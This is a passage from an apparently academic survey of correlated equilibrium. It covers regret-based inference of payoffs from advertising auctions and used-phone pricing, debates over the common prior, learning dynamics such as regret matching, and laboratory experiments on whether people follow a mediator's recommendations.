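Payments are in money, which fixes the unit of payoff. Bids that would have brought more clicks give upper bounds on v, and bids that would have brought fewer give lower bounds.

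Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks in a day for $40. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for $70, and a lower one 70 clicks for $10. If the advertiser had no regret, the 20 extra clicks were worth at most $30, so a click is worth at most $1.50. The 30 clicks that the lower bid would have lost were worth at least the $30 it would have saved, so a click is worth at least $1. Allowing $3 of regret per day widens the range to $0.90 to $1.65.

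If the higher bid had cost only $50, the upper limit would fall to $0.50, below the lower limit of $1, and no value would fit with zero regret. The smallest possible regret would be $6, at a value of $0.80. The advertiser could have bought the same 100 clicks for $34 by using the low bid 40% of the time and the high bid 60%, so the way it varied its bid made it overpay by $6.

Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of consistent pairs of v and ε the rationalizable set. It is convex because the payoff is linear in v, but they warn that it can have any shape in other games with other kinds of private information. To compute the set, the observer needs only one curve, which gives the extra cost of buying a given number of extra clicks with a fixed bid. Under mild conditions, an estimate from N auctions differs from the true set by order (log N / N)^(1/3). An earlier method that assumed equilibrium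 had an error of order N^(−1/3), so dropping that assumption reduces precision only slightly.

They applied the method to a week of Bing data for nine advertisers that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour. Each advertiser had many listings, which are individual advertisements with their own bids. For each listing, they estimated the advertiser's value as the one that minimized regret as a share of the best achievable payoff. In a typical account, about 30% of listings had regret that was practically zero or negative. Regret can be negative because a bid that changes at the right times can beat any fixed bid. Regret in the other 70% was spread almost evenly between 0% and 40%. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated value.

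These regrets are lower limits because the method chooses the value that minimizes each bidder's regret, and the regret at the true value may be higher. A low figure therefore shows that some value would make the bidding sensible, but not that the bidder's true regret was low. By choosing one value per listing, the researchers also gave up the main advantage of reporting a set.

*Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) computed the full sets for nine of the most active bidders in each of six markets. It notes that the shape of the set depends on how a bidder learns, so the data could reveal something about the bidder's algorithm as well as its value.

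### Bidders whose values were known

Checking the estimates requires bidders whose values the researcher knows. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) uses such data from the pair's earlier experiment with 120 people. Groups of five competed for five advertising positions in 1,500 auctions, one per second, and could change their bids at any time. The experiment randomly assigned values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click to the five members of each group. Half the groups used GSP auctions, and the other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) format, in which bidding one's true value is always best.

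The bidders did not reach an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, even in VCG auctions where the researchers had told them their values. Regret fell with experience, and in the second half of the session the average bidder's regret was 10–20% of the best payoff from a fixed bid. It ranged from less than 6% for bidders assigned the highest value to more than half for those assigned the lowest. The low-value bidders should usually have accepted the worst position, but they kept overbidding to escape it. Because the values were assigned at random, differences between the people cannot explain this pattern.

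None of the 60 people in the GSP auctions achieved negative regret, whereas many of the Bing listings did. Real advertisers with bidding software may bid better than the participants. But the Bing figures would look better even if both groups bid equally well, because Nekipelov and colleagues had to estimate the advertisers' values, while Nisan and Noti knew the participants' values.

Minimising regret recovered bidders' values about as accurately as assuming equilibrium did. In VCG auctions its overall error was 23.37% of the true value, against 23.38% for averaging a person's bids. In GSP auctions its error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods, and only the difference from 30.6% was statistically significant. All the methods did worst on low-value bidders. In GSP auctions, the regret method's estimates for the lowest-value group averaged 137% of the true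 value.

This bias may affect the Bing results too. If the method overestimates the values of advertisers who overbid, it also exaggerates how far below their value they bid. Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers appeared to underbid slightly more on listings with more regret, and suggested that these advertisers were still experimenting. Some of them could instead be low-value advertisers bidding too much.

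### Using the whole regret curve

Nisan and Noti (2017) correct part of this error in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* by looking at more than the point of least regret. They illustrate the idea with a game that people played 200 times. The table shows the row player's payoffs, one of which is hidden, and how often each outcome occurred.

| | Left | Right |
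|---|---|---|
| Up | x (7%) | 0 (4%) |
| Down | 9 (61%) | 10 (28%) |

The row player earned 0.07x + 8.29 on average. Always playing Down would have earned 9.32, and always playing Up would have earned 0.68x. Regret is lowest when these two are equal, at x ≈ 13.7, which is also the value an observer would infer by assuming a Nash equilibrium. Each unit above 13.7 adds 0.61 to the player's regret, but each unit below it adds only 0.07, because the player rarely chose Up and so x had little effect on their average payoff. If the player makes small mistakes, x could easily be much lower than 13.7 but hardly any higher.

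The quantal regret method therefore takes a weighted average of all possible values, where each value has weight

exp(−λ · regret).

With λ = 3, the estimate is 10.2. The true value is 10, where the player's regret is 0.33, almost five times the minimum of 0.07.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule if people are exponentially less likely to play in ways that they would regret more. Of all distributions over the possible values with a given average regret, this one also has the highest entropy. Maximum entropy therefore still applies, but to the observer's uncertainty about payoffs instead of behaviour.

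Nisan and Noti tested the method on 108 sessions of two-by-two games, hiding one payoff at a time, and on their own auction data. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, in payoff units for the games and in coins for the auctions.

| Data | Assuming equilibrium | Least regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| VCG auctions | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| GSP auctions | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

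In the two-by-two games, least regret does slightly better than equilibrium only because of rounding to whole numbers. The two methods otherwise give identical answers. In the auctions, an observer who ignored the bids and guessed the average value of 33 for everyone would have an error of 8.5 coins. That is smaller than the error of either equilibrium method in GSP auctions, and only slightly larger than that of least regret. Only quantal regret clearly improves on this guess in both auction formats.

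Some of the improvement may arise because a weighted average pulls estimates towards the middle of the range that the observer considers possible, which was 0 to 22 in the two-by-two games. The method still worked with much wider ranges, though it then needed a larger λ. In constant-sum games, however, the least-regret estimate did better than the weighted average when the observer used both players' regrets together.

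### When the observer does not know what the players knew

So far we have assumed that the observer knows everything relevant about the players' situation except their payoffs. But players often have information that the observer lacks. A firm deciding whether to open a shop may have studied local demand or may be guessing, and the observer would infer different payoffs from the same decision in the two cases.

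Bayes correlated equilibrium, which Bergemann and Morris developed in 2013 and 2016, handles this without a guess about who knew what. Let θ be the state of the world, such as the level of demand, and let ψ(θ) be its probability. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution p over actions and states that meets two conditions. Consistency requires the probabilities of each state to add up to ψ(θ). Obedience requires, for every player i and every pair of actions x and y,

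Σ p(x, a₋ᵢ, θ) · [uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the other players' actions and the states. This is the correlated equilibrium condition with an average over states added. If the observer is sure that players see certain signals, the condition must hold separately for each signal.

These are exactly the distributions that can arise when players respond optimally to whatever further information they have. If a firm opens a shop after several different market reports, and opening is the best choice after each, then opening is also the best choice on average over those reports. Obedience therefore holds even for someone who knows only that the firm opened. Conversely, any distribution that satisfies obedience can arise if each player's only extra information is a private recommendation of which action to take. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect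 information* (2019) uses the result for single decision-makers, who may each have different information.

The example of a driver at a blind crossing shows how much the assumption about information matters. Another car is coming on 20% of trips. The driver gets 1 for crossing safely, loses k in a crash and gets 0 for stopping. A camera records the following.

| | Road clear | Car coming |
|---|---|---|
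| Driver goes | 70% | 5% |
| Driver stops | 10% | 15% |

If the driver knows only the overall 20% risk, going and stopping must be equally good, so k = 4. If the driver can see the whole road, no sensible payoffs explain the crashes. An observer who allows for any information uses obedience instead. Going is worthwhile if 0.70 ≥ 0.05k and stopping if 0.10 ≤ 0.15k, so k can be anywhere from 0.67 to 14. If the camera records only that the driver goes on 75% of trips, k could be anything from 0.25 up.

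In practice the observer usually sees actions but not states, as in the last case. For each candidate payoff, the unknowns are the probabilities p(a, θ). They must satisfy consistency and obedience, and their sum over θ must equal the observed frequency of each combination of actions a. These constraints are linear, so a linear programme can check whether the candidate fits. Tamer and colleagues apply this test to auctions and add confidence regions for finite samples.

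The resulting sets can be very wide. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) estimated payoffs from the locations of McDonald's and Burger King restaurants under three assumptions about the minimum information the chains had. Under all three, Bayes correlated equilibrium, which Magnolfi and Roncoroni had used before, gave a much larger set than a stricter concept in which each chain also learns from its rival's decision. The stricter concept still allows for unknown information, but it suits only markets where firms have had time to observe one another and adjust.

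### Prices of used smartphones

Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, combine private information with the low-regret assumption of the advertising studies. For sellers who leave pricing to algorithms, the case they have in mind, the assumption is that in the long run no seller could have earned more by committing to a fixed price for each level of its costs. They prove that this holds if and only if the average of play over time approaches the set of Bayes coarse correlated equilibria, in which players know their own information but not their recommendation when they consider deviating. A 2021 version by Lomys, Magnolfi and Roncoroni used swap regret, which leads to Bayes correlated equilibrium instead.

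Average play can keep moving within the set of equilibria forever, so the observer cannot treat the data as repeated draws from one distribution. Lomys and Magnolfi base their margins of error on how quickly such algorithms are guaranteed to reduce regret. The guaranteed rate also determines how large ε should be, which the observer of the two drivers had to guess. Weaker assumptions about the algorithms give wider margins.

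They applied the method to the largest sellers on Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones. They estimated that these sellers' costs were $56 to $90 below the prices on centralised platforms, and that their average markups were $21 to $51 per phone. Gazelle, which buys and resells phones itself, earned substantially more per phone, especially on newer models.

The estimates depend on the sellers having low regret. Lomys and Magnolfi chose the largest sellers because they change prices often and are the most likely to use pricing software, but the data do not show which software they used. The assumption would fail if the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together, because a seller could then have earned more in the short run by undercutting the others. Lomys and Magnolfi therefore recommend the method for markets with many sellers, where such collusion is less likely.

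### Predicting from a set

A set of payoffs does not by itself predict behaviour, and deriving a prediction from it can increase the ambiguity. With the weight on getting across fixed at 1, the record from the 60/40 traffic light is consistent with every k ≥ 0. In a correlated equilibrium, the drivers can crash in up to 1/(1 + 2k) of meetings, which is 4.8% for k = 10 and 100% for k = 0. An observer who accepts any equilibrium under any payoff in the set therefore cannot rule out any crash rate.

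The ICE polytope for the same knowledge about payoffs permits no crashes. It contains only behaviour acceptable under every payoff in the set, whereas the payoff-set observer allows behaviour acceptable under at least one. The polytope still permits many predictions, and MaxEnt ICE chooses the one with the highest entropy.

Even after the payoffs are narrowed down, a forecast still requires a rule for selecting an equilibrium. For the drivers with recorded rates of 10% and 8%, an allowance of 0.1 put k between 10.1 and 21.5. Across this range, the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium has both drivers stopping in 30% or 31% of meetings, whereas the record shows both stopping in 83%. Better information about k would hardly change the forecast, because the error comes from the selection rule.

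No selection rule is needed for questions that have the same answer for every payoff in the set. At the bridge in the earlier example, the observer of the 60/40 light can predict, without knowing k, that drivers who like getting across will always go. But if the city builds a second crossing with no traffic light, the observer can't tell from the set of payoffs which driver will usually go first.

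## Reasons to expect correlated equilibrium from rational or learning agents

Game theorists have two main arguments for expecting players to reach a correlated equilibrium without a coordinating device such as a traffic light. One is based on what rational players believe about each other, and the other on how players adjust to experience. An observer also needs to know what kind of record such players would leave, and the arguments help less with that.

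### Rational players with a common prior

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) models each player as choosing a definite action for reasons of their own, without randomizing. Probabilities describe only the other players' uncertainty about that choice. The model makes four assumptions.

1. There is a list of possible states of the world. Each state settles everything a player might be unsure about, including what every player does.
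2. Each player knows something about the true state, and always knows their own action.
3. All players have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities for the states before anyone learns anything private. They update it on what they know.
4. In every state, each player's action maximises their expected payoff given what they know. It is then common knowledge that everyone is rational: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

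In every state where a player chooses x, x is at least as good as y given what the player knows. So x is also at least as good on average over those states, as with the firm and its market reports in the previous section, and this is the correlated equilibrium condition. The converse also holds, because any correlated equilibrium fits the model if the states are the recommendations and each player knows only their own.

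The players' actions can be correlated even if they have never communicated. Aumann's example is two people who went to the same business school. A third player who doesn't know what the school teaches may think the two will probably act alike, without being able to guess what they will do.

The distribution in this theorem is a belief the players share, and if that belief is wrong, it can differ from the frequencies an observer records. Suppose both drivers in Chicken are certain that a traffic light never shows green to both of them, but a fault makes it do so in 5% of meetings, and each driver crosses alone in 47.5%. Both drivers choose rationally and share a prior, but either would gain 0.5 − 0.475 = 0.025 on average by stopping on green, so the recorded play is not a correlated equilibrium.

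### The dispute over the common prior

Aumann regards the common prior as his only assumption that does not follow from the Bayesian approach. He defends it by arguing that probabilities differ from tastes, since it makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is but not what one ought to like. People with different information can reasonably assign different probabilities, but he sees no rational basis for people who have always had the same information to do so.

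The common prior assumption has strong consequences. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people share a prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that disagreement about the value of shares should then not lead people to trade them, since each side can learn from the other's willingness to trade. In practice, people do trade shares because they disagree about their value.

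Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, argues that the common-prior assumption fails on either of two readings. The first is that there was a real time before the players had private information. Bayesian theory does not require their beliefs to agree at that time, and each player would also have needed beliefs about their own future choices. The second is that there was no such time, and the states are just a notation for what the players now believe about one another, in which case the "prior" does not describe anyone's beliefs.

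Aumann replied in the same year. According to Hédoin, he argued that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, and that a common prior follows if people with the same information have the same probabilities and update by Bayes' rule. Hédoin objects that the first condition practically restates the common-prior assumption. The objection seems right, because the reply clarifies what the assumption means but gives a doubter no new reason to accept it.

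Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, give it a meaning that requires no earlier stage. They use an example of Gul's, which we can restate with two people, Ann and Bob. Ann knows whether it is raining. Bob doesn't, and his probability of rain is either 40% or 50%, which Ann considers equally likely. All this is common knowledge. Now consider a ticket with these payoffs:

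| | Bob's probability is 40% | Bob's probability is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.22 |
| No rain | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Ann values the ticket at 0.11 whatever the weather, and Bob values it at 0.12 whichever probability he holds. If Ann sells it to him for 0.115, both expect to gain, and both know it. This could not happen with a common prior, because Ann's average gain would be Bob's average loss. Bonanno and Nehring show that for two people, a weak form of the common prior is equivalent to having no commonly known disagreement of this kind. Aumann's theorem requires a stronger form, in which nobody holds false beliefs and this is common belief. The drivers at the faulty light do not meet that condition.

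An observer could hardly test the common prior assumption by questioning the players. Lipman (2003) shows in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* that if the players' priors differ but rule out the same states, then for any finite level, some other model with a common prior matches what the players believe, what they believe about others' beliefs, and so on up to that level.

### Rationality without a common prior

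If each player has their own prior, the same averaging argument gives only a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best according to their own probabilities. Aumann uses a zero-sum game to show how little this implies. The table lists what the column player pays the row player.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

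The only correlated equilibrium is Top–Left. But suppose the players never use Top or Left, and each believes they will win 9 from the other with probability 2/3 and lose 9 otherwise. Each then expects to win 3 on average. Switching to Top or Left would bring only 2, so neither wants to change.

*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) works out exactly what common knowledge of rationality implies without a common prior. Players can use any action that survives the repeated removal of strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if some other action, or a random mixture of actions, does better than it whatever the other players do. In the Moulin and Vial game, this gives the same prediction as correlated equilibrium. In Chicken, it removes nothing, so two drivers could crash at every meeting, each rationally certain that the other was about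 to stop.

Brandenburger and Dekel also prove that these are the actions played in a posteriori equilibria, Aumann's term for subjective correlated equilibria in which every choice is optimal even after events the player thought impossible. Without this requirement, a player could plan a dominated action for such an event, and an opponent who thought the event possible could choose a reply to that action.

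Nash equilibrium needs stronger assumptions about beliefs. Brandenburger and Dekel assume that any two players agree about what a third will do, that each player thinks the others act independently, and that private information never changes these beliefs.

### Bets that an outsider could exploit

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, derive correlated equilibrium from the principle that players should not let an outsider take money from them without risk. A player who chooses x over y reveals that they would accept a small bet that pays the difference in payoff between x and y and is void if they don't choose x. The outsider takes the other side of such bets. The players' behaviour is jointly coherent if no combination of these bets gives the outsider a profit at the outcome that occurs without risking a loss at any other outcome.

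In the Moulin and Vial game, Top gives the row player a higher payoff than Bottom in every column, by 2, 1 or 2 depending on the column. An outsider who bets on that difference wins whenever the row player chooses Bottom. To profit when the players choose Top–Right, the outsider needs two bets, staking 3 on "Top instead of Bottom" and 1 on "Left instead of Right". The second bet wins 2 at Top–Right and 4 at Middle–Right. It loses 6 at Bottom–Right, but the first bet wins 6 there, so the outsider can never lose overall.

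The outcomes that no such scheme can exploit are those with positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, no deviation gains on average, so the outsider's average winnings cannot be positive. If the outsider never loses, the winnings must therefore be zero at every outcome with positive probability, so none of these outcomes can be exploited. The converse follows from linear-programming duality.

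Nau and McCardle emphasise that the common prior here is derived rather than assumed, because duality supplies the shared probabilities. The result requires players to be willing to bet openly. It also assumes they are risk-neutral, though *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games* extends it to risk-averse players by reinterpreting the common prior.

The no-arbitrage argument restricts which outcomes can occur in a single game, but not how often each occurs over many games. Every outcome of Chicken has positive probability in the mixed Nash equilibrium, so the outsider cannot make a sure profit even if the drivers crash every day. Predicting these frequencies requires an argument about repeated play.

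### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, assume no reasoning about other players' beliefs. Each player keeps a record of past rounds and asks whether a different action would have done better. After round t, a player who has just played x calculates the regret for each alternative y:

Rₜ(x, y) = (1/t) · Σ [uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ)],

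where the sum runs over the rounds in which the player chose x. In the next round, the player switches to y with probability

max(Rₜ(x, y), 0) / μ,

and otherwise repeats x. The constant μ must be large enough to leave some chance of repeating x. In Chicken, no driver can ever gain more than 10 by changing action, so μ = 20 is enough.

Suppose the drivers crash in round 1. Each would have gained 10 by stopping, so each now stops with probability 10/20 = 1/2. Say driver 2 stops and driver 1 doesn't. The table shows what happens while driver 1 keeps going.

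| Round | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 1's regret for going | Chance that driver 1 now stops | Driver 2's regret for the action just played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes | Goes | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | Goes | Stops | (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 | 22.5% | −5 |
| 3 | Goes | Stops | (10 − 2)/3 ≈ 2.7 | 13.3% | −6.7 |
| 4 | Goes | Stops | (10 − 3)/4 = 1.75 | 8.75% | −7.5 |

Driver 2's regret is negative from round 2 on, so he keeps stopping. Each time driver 1 crosses alone, he offsets a tenth of his regret from the crash. If he crosses in every round from 2 to 11, which has a probability of about 52%, his regret is zero after round 11 and neither driver changes again. If he stops in any of those rounds, the drivers take longer to settle.

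Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if all players follow this rule, the frequencies of joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one, though they need not converge to a single point in it. The theorem does not imply that a pair of drivers will learn anything like the 60/40 traffic light, and the pair above ends up in a pure Nash equilibrium. Other pairs may settle on the reverse arrangement, so data pooled from many pairs can again look like a traffic light.

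### Calibrated forecasts

*Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) studies players who forecast each other's actions and choose the best reply to the forecast. A driver's forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the other driver goes on 30% of the days when the forecast chance of going was 30%. A forecaster has to randomise to guarantee calibration whatever the other driver does.

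If both players' forecasts are calibrated, the frequencies of joint actions again approach the set of correlated equilibria. The proof uses the same averaging step as Aumann's. We group the days on which a driver went straight by that driver's forecast. In each group, going was the best reply to the forecast, and the forecast matched what the other driver did on those days, so going was at least as good as stopping on average across all the groups. Calibration takes the place of the common prior, and because it concerns actual frequencies, it rules out lasting mistakes such as the drivers' trust in the faulty light.

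Foster and Vohra also prove a converse, that for every correlated equilibrium, some calibrated forecasting rule leads the players to it. Calibration therefore gives an observer no reason to expect any particular equilibrium, including the one with the highest entropy.

### Why learning does not generally lead to Nash equilibrium

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's behaviour doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. Regret matching is uncoupled, since each player needs only their own payoffs and the record of play. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) show in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that certain uncoupled rules do not always lead to a Nash equilibrium.

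Their theorem applies to continuous-time rules under which each player's mixed strategy changes smoothly and without randomness, depending only on all players' current strategies and the player's own payoffs. No such rule converges stably to the Nash equilibrium in every game of a family that includes a particular three-player game, with two actions per player, and all the games close to it. Each of these games has only one Nash equilibrium, so the failure is not due to players having to choose between several.

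The theorem does not rule out success in special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games. It also does not cover rules that use memory and randomness, as regret matching does, so it cannot be compared directly with the positive result for correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, find that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium whenever one exists.

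Such a search can be very slow. Hart and Mansour (2010), in *How Long to Equilibrium?*, make a fairer comparison by counting how much information players must exchange when each initially knows only their own payoffs. In the worst case, this amount grows exponentially with the number of players for Nash equilibrium, but only polynomially for correlated equilibrium.

### Weaker learners and dominated actions

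Many standard learning algorithms guarantee only low external regret, so their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This guarantee is weak because coarse correlated equilibria can include strictly dominated actions, as in two of the three outcomes of the Moulin and Vial device described earlier. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2013) note in *No-Regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* that a coarse correlated equilibrium can even consist entirely of dominated actions.

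Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Either can also honk, which only lowers that driver's payoff by 1/3, so honking is strictly dominated. Suppose they both keep left in half of their meetings and both keep right in the other half, always honking. Each gets an average of 2/3. A driver who always kept left, or always kept right, without honking would average only 1/2, so neither driver has external regret.

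An observer who assumed correlated equilibrium would infer that honking costs drivers nothing, or even that they enjoy it. If the observer assumed only low external regret, they would infer that honking costs at most 1/2, a wider range that includes the true cost.

Low swap regret rules out such behaviour but is harder to guarantee. With N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a learner can reduce average external regret to ε in about log N/ε² rounds. The older methods for swap regret, including Blum and Mansour's, need about N/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. In 2023, Peng and Rubinstein (*Fast Swap Regret Minimization and Applications to Approximate Correlated Equilibria*) and Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (*From External to Swap Regret 2.0*) found an alternative that needs (log N)^O(1/ε) rounds. The second paper also reduces the computation per round from at least order N² to order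 N.

The improvement is large only if the players tolerate a lot of regret. If we set all hidden constants to 1, then with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.5, the older formula gives 4,000 rounds and the newer one about 50. With ε = 0.1, the older formula gives 100,000 rounds and the newer one about 250 million. Dagan and colleagues prove that, against a worst-case environment, the number of rounds must either grow roughly like N/ε² or be exponential in a power of 1/ε.

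The 2023 methods still run in polynomial time for any fixed ε in games with many steps, where N, the number of complete plans, is huge. But *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) shows that no method achieves low swap regret in a number of rounds polynomial in both the size of the game tree and 1/ε. Correlated equilibrium is therefore a plausible long-run outcome for agents with few actions and many rounds, but much less plausible for agents with a huge number of plans and little time.

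### What an observer can do with averages

All these learning results concern averages over time. Suppose driver 1 goes on odd days and driver 2 on even days, and both forecast this correctly. Over all days combined, their play matches a traffic light that lets each driver go half the time. An observer who ignores the dates will predict a 50/50 split and incur a log-loss of 1 bit per day, while one who notices the pattern can predict perfectly. As with the two crossings pooled earlier, the correlation comes only from combining days on which play differed.

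Slower changes lead to worse predictions. If driver 1 had priority for 60 days and driver 2 has had it for the last 40, the record matches what the 60/40 light would produce. An observer who treats the days as independent draws will give driver 1 a 60% chance of crossing tomorrow, even though driver 2 will almost certainly be the one to cross.

Dependence between observations also weakens the sample bound for MaxEnt ICE. If the drivers choose an arrangement at random and keep it for 100 meetings before choosing again, Chicken with two features requires 1,150 arrangements, or 115,000 meetings, instead of the 1,150 meetings calculated earlier.

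Payoff inference is less vulnerable to dependence between rounds, because a low-regret learner's guarantee applies to the rounds actually played. The regret inequalities therefore hold for the complete record, as in the studies of advertisers and smartphone sellers, even if the rounds are not independent draws.

But the guarantee may not hold for part of a record. Suppose a driver who uses regret matching has crashed once and then crossed alone 1,000 times, and now meets a new driver who never stops. He will crash 100 times before the rule gives him any chance of stopping, because his earlier crossings outweigh the new losses. His regret over the whole history is close to zero, but in each of the last 100 meetings he could have gained 10 by stopping. An observer who saw only those meetings could not explain them as a correlated equilibrium with any sensible payoffs.

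An observer can check for such changes by fitting a prediction to the earlier part of the record and testing it on the later part. Testing on randomly chosen days would hide them, because the fitting and test samples would contain the same mixture of old and new behaviour.

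## Whether people and AI agents play correlated equilibria

In a laboratory the experimenter sets the payoffs, so they can check directly whether play is a correlated equilibrium. Most of the experiments use a version of Chicken. Some test whether people obey a mediator who sends them correlated signals. Others have no mediator and test whether pairs gradually move towards correlated equilibrium as they adjust to each other. Neither kind settles whether correlated equilibrium predicts behaviour better than Nash equilibrium does.

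### Obeying a mediator

In *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) privately recommended to each of two players whether to go or stop. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) reproduces the payoffs: each player gets 3 points if both go and 39 if both stop, while a player who goes alone gets 48 and the other gets 9. In 75% of cases, one player was told to go and the other to stop. In the rest, both were told to stop. If both players had always followed the recommendations, each would have averaged 31.1 points, about ten more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium. People followed roughly 80% of the recommendations and earned more than in the mixed equilibrium, but less than if they had followed them all.

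People might have followed the recommendations because they liked the higher payoffs, or because they wanted to please the experimenter. Duffy and Feltovich designed their experiment to separate these motives from equilibrium reasoning. They recruited 192 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, for 16 sessions of 12. Each person played 40 rounds of Chicken, 20 with recommendations, against changing partners. If both players went, each got 0, and if both stopped, each got 7. If only one went, that player got 9 and the other got 3.

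The researchers announced in advance how they would draw the recommendations, and used a different distribution in each of four treatments. The "very good" distribution was the only one of the four that was not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to stop could usually expect the other to stop too, and would then do better by going.

| Treatment | Recommended: both go / one goes / both stop | Payoff if all obey | Obeyed "go" | Obeyed "stop" | Actual payoff |
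|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 / 100% / 0 | 6.0 | 56.7% | 77.7% | 5.65 |
| Good | 0 / 67% / 33% | 6.3 | 73.5% | 73.2% | 5.44 |
| Bad | 20% / 80% / 0 | 4.8 | 47.7% | 63.1% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 0 / 20% / 80% | 6.8 | 51.1% | 60.8% | 5.35 |

Someone who ignored the recommendations and played the mixed Nash equilibrium would have matched "go" 40% of the time and "stop" 60%. Compared with this benchmark, people clearly followed the Nash and good recommendations but hardly followed the others. In the last five rounds of the very good treatment, they followed "go" only 23% of the time. They were therefore not complying just to please the experimenter or simply following the recommendations with the highest promised payoffs.

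The evidence is weaker than a sample of 192 people would usually provide, because people in the same session affect one another. The independent units are therefore the sessions, and each treatment had four. With so few, the test that Duffy and Feltovich use can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even when all four sessions exceed the benchmark. Average payoffs did not differ significantly between treatments.

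Partial obedience also weakens the correlation between the two players' actions. If everyone had followed the recommendations, it would have been −1 in the Nash treatment and −0.5 in the good treatment. The outcome frequencies imply a correlation of about −0.18 in both. It was close to zero in the rounds without recommendations.

Obedience also depends on the type of game and signal, and expected payoffs predict it poorly. *Coordination in 2 x 2 Games by Following Recommendations from Correlated Equilibria* (Bone, Drouvelis and Ray, 2013) compared Chicken with two versions of Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one. It used a public device, whose signal both players see, and a private one. The devices had the same expected payoffs in equilibrium, yet obedience differed significantly. *On the empirical relevance of correlated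 equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022) reports that people followed the public device and coordinated more in the symmetric Battle of the Sexes than in Chicken. In a revised analysis of the Chicken data, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) found that obedience varied within each device as well as between them.

The mediator's wording of the signal can also affect how well people coordinate. Friedman and colleagues report that Duffy, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Coordination via correlation*, found that people playing Battle of the Sexes coordinated better with direct messages than with indirect ones.

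In an online experiment with 2,600 people, Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) tested a policy that reveals part of the available information as a recommendation designed to maximise the group's welfare. The policy did no better than revealing everything, because too few people followed the recommendation. This was true even when individual and group interests coincided, and people followed the recommendation less often when those interests conflicted.

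### Doubt about the other player

A recommendation is worth following only if the other player is likely to follow theirs. Cason and Sharma tested this by replacing the partner with a robot that always followed its recommendations. People then followed theirs too, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma conclude that people had disobeyed recommendations when playing with human partners because they did not know what those partners expected, not because they cared about who earned what. Duffy and Feltovich, looking at the same data, think that social preferences and mistakes also played some part.

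The equilibrium that Cason and Sharma chose was unusually sensitive to players' doubts about whether their partners would obey. With the payoffs above, if everyone obeys, a player told to stop faces a partner who will go with probability 60%, so both actions have an expected payoff of 21. If partners instead obey each recommendation 80% of the time, that probability falls to 56%, and disobeying "stop" pays 0.6 more than obeying. An observer might take this disobedience as evidence against equilibrium reasoning, although it was the best response to how partners were likely to act.

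In Duffy and Feltovich's game, going earns more than stopping only if the partner goes less than 40% of the time. If everyone obeyed in the bad treatment, a player told to go would face a one-third chance that the partner goes too. At the rates at which people actually obeyed, the chance was 40.5%, so a player told to go had nothing to gain by complying. In the good treatment, the chance was only 27%.

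Duffy and Feltovich conclude that it is particularly hard to get people to follow an equilibrium that pays less than the available Nash equilibria. But their bad equilibrium was also more fragile than the good one when players were told to go, and its probabilities were harder to work out, as a referee pointed out. A milder version could help separate these explanations. If the mediator told both players to go in 12% of rounds instead of 20%, full obedience would pay 5.28, still less than the 5.4 of the mixed equilibrium, but a player told to go would face only a 21% risk that the partner goes too.

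Justified doubt about partners does not explain all of the disobedience. In the Nash treatment, partners told to stop went anyway only 22% of the time, so obeying "go" paid about 0.9 more than stopping. People still disobeyed "go" 43% of the time. Either they were far too pessimistic about their partners, or they were making mistakes.

### Repeated play without a mediator

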